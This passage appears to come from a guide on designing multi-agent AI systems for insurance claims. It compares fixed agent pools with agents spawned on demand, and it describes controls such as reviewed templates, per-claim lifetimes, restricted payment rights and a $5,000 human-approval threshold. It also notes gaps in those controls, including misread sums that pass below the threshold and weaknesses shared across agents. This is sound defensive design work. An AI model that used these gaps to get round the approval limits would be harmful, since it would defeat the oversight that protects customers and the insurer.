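A one-off approval shouldn't add a template to the catalogue. A reviewer may decide after 15 minutes that a translator can safely read one police report, but that review is much weaker evidence than several hundred test claims. If the system needs translators every week, staff can test the template properly and then add it.

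### The insurer's combined design

The insurer could rebuild its system as follows.

| Choice | Fixed | Open | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates agents | Ordinary code creates every agent, and no agent can create another | A model proposes which roles a claim needs | Choosing roles takes judgement, but enforcing rules doesn't |
| When | Only after a claim arrives, with at most four agents per claim unless a person allows more | The order, and whether to add an agent after seeing results | Some claims turn out to be more complicated than they looked |
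| Template | Six reviewed and signed versions | The claim number and the documents to read, plus new templates that a person approves | Staff can test each role without having to foresee every claim |
| Rights | Each template's tools, with payments only to the customer's stored account and only for the assessed sum | Which claim's files the agent can open | Agents in the same role need different data |
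| Lifetime | One claim at most, with a time limit, a separate environment and no saved memory | How soon the agent finishes | A fault in one agent's context can't carry over to the next claim |

For the burst pipe, the model specifies an invoice reader, a photo examiner and a policy checker. The code finds all three in the catalogue, gives each an environment and an identity that work only for this claim, and starts them. The policy checker proposes a sum. The code then starts a payment agent with that sum and the stored account number. A person has to approve the payment only if it exceeds $5,000.

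The stolen bicycle case takes longer because the catalogue has no translator. The model requests one, and a reviewer approves an agent that can only read the police report and return text. The customer may wait an hour for this, whereas the original Design B would have created the translator at once.

This design restores much of what Design A offered. Staff know the roles and their tools in advance, and the payment agent can't send money to an account that appeared in a customer's document. But if the reader agent misreads $400 as $4,000 and the policy checker accepts it, the payment can still go out without human approval because it is below the limit that requires it. All the agents may also share a model and its weaknesses. The insurer has more software to maintain, and the code that creates agents needs as much protection as the payment system.

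### When to keep a fixed pool

A fully fixed pool makes sense when the work needs the same roles every time, because the ability to create agents on demand would then add a component that can fail and bring little benefit. The case is stronger if mistakes are severe and hard to reverse, or if someone has to test the exact combination of agents beforehand. For example, agents that operate switches at a power station should probably not be able to add another agent during a fault. A fixed pool also helps when nobody is available to judge unusual requests, provided the agents can stop safely when a task doesn't fit. The agents' permissions and software versions have to stay fixed as well, or the system will soon differ from the one that was approved.

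The insurer could use both designs by sorting its claims first. If 95% of claims need only intake, assessment and payment, three standing agents could handle those 380 claims a day, with the agents' memory wiped after each claim. The other 20 could go to the combined design. At four agents per claim, the deployer would create 80 agents a day instead of 1,600, which is few enough for a person to look at every one.
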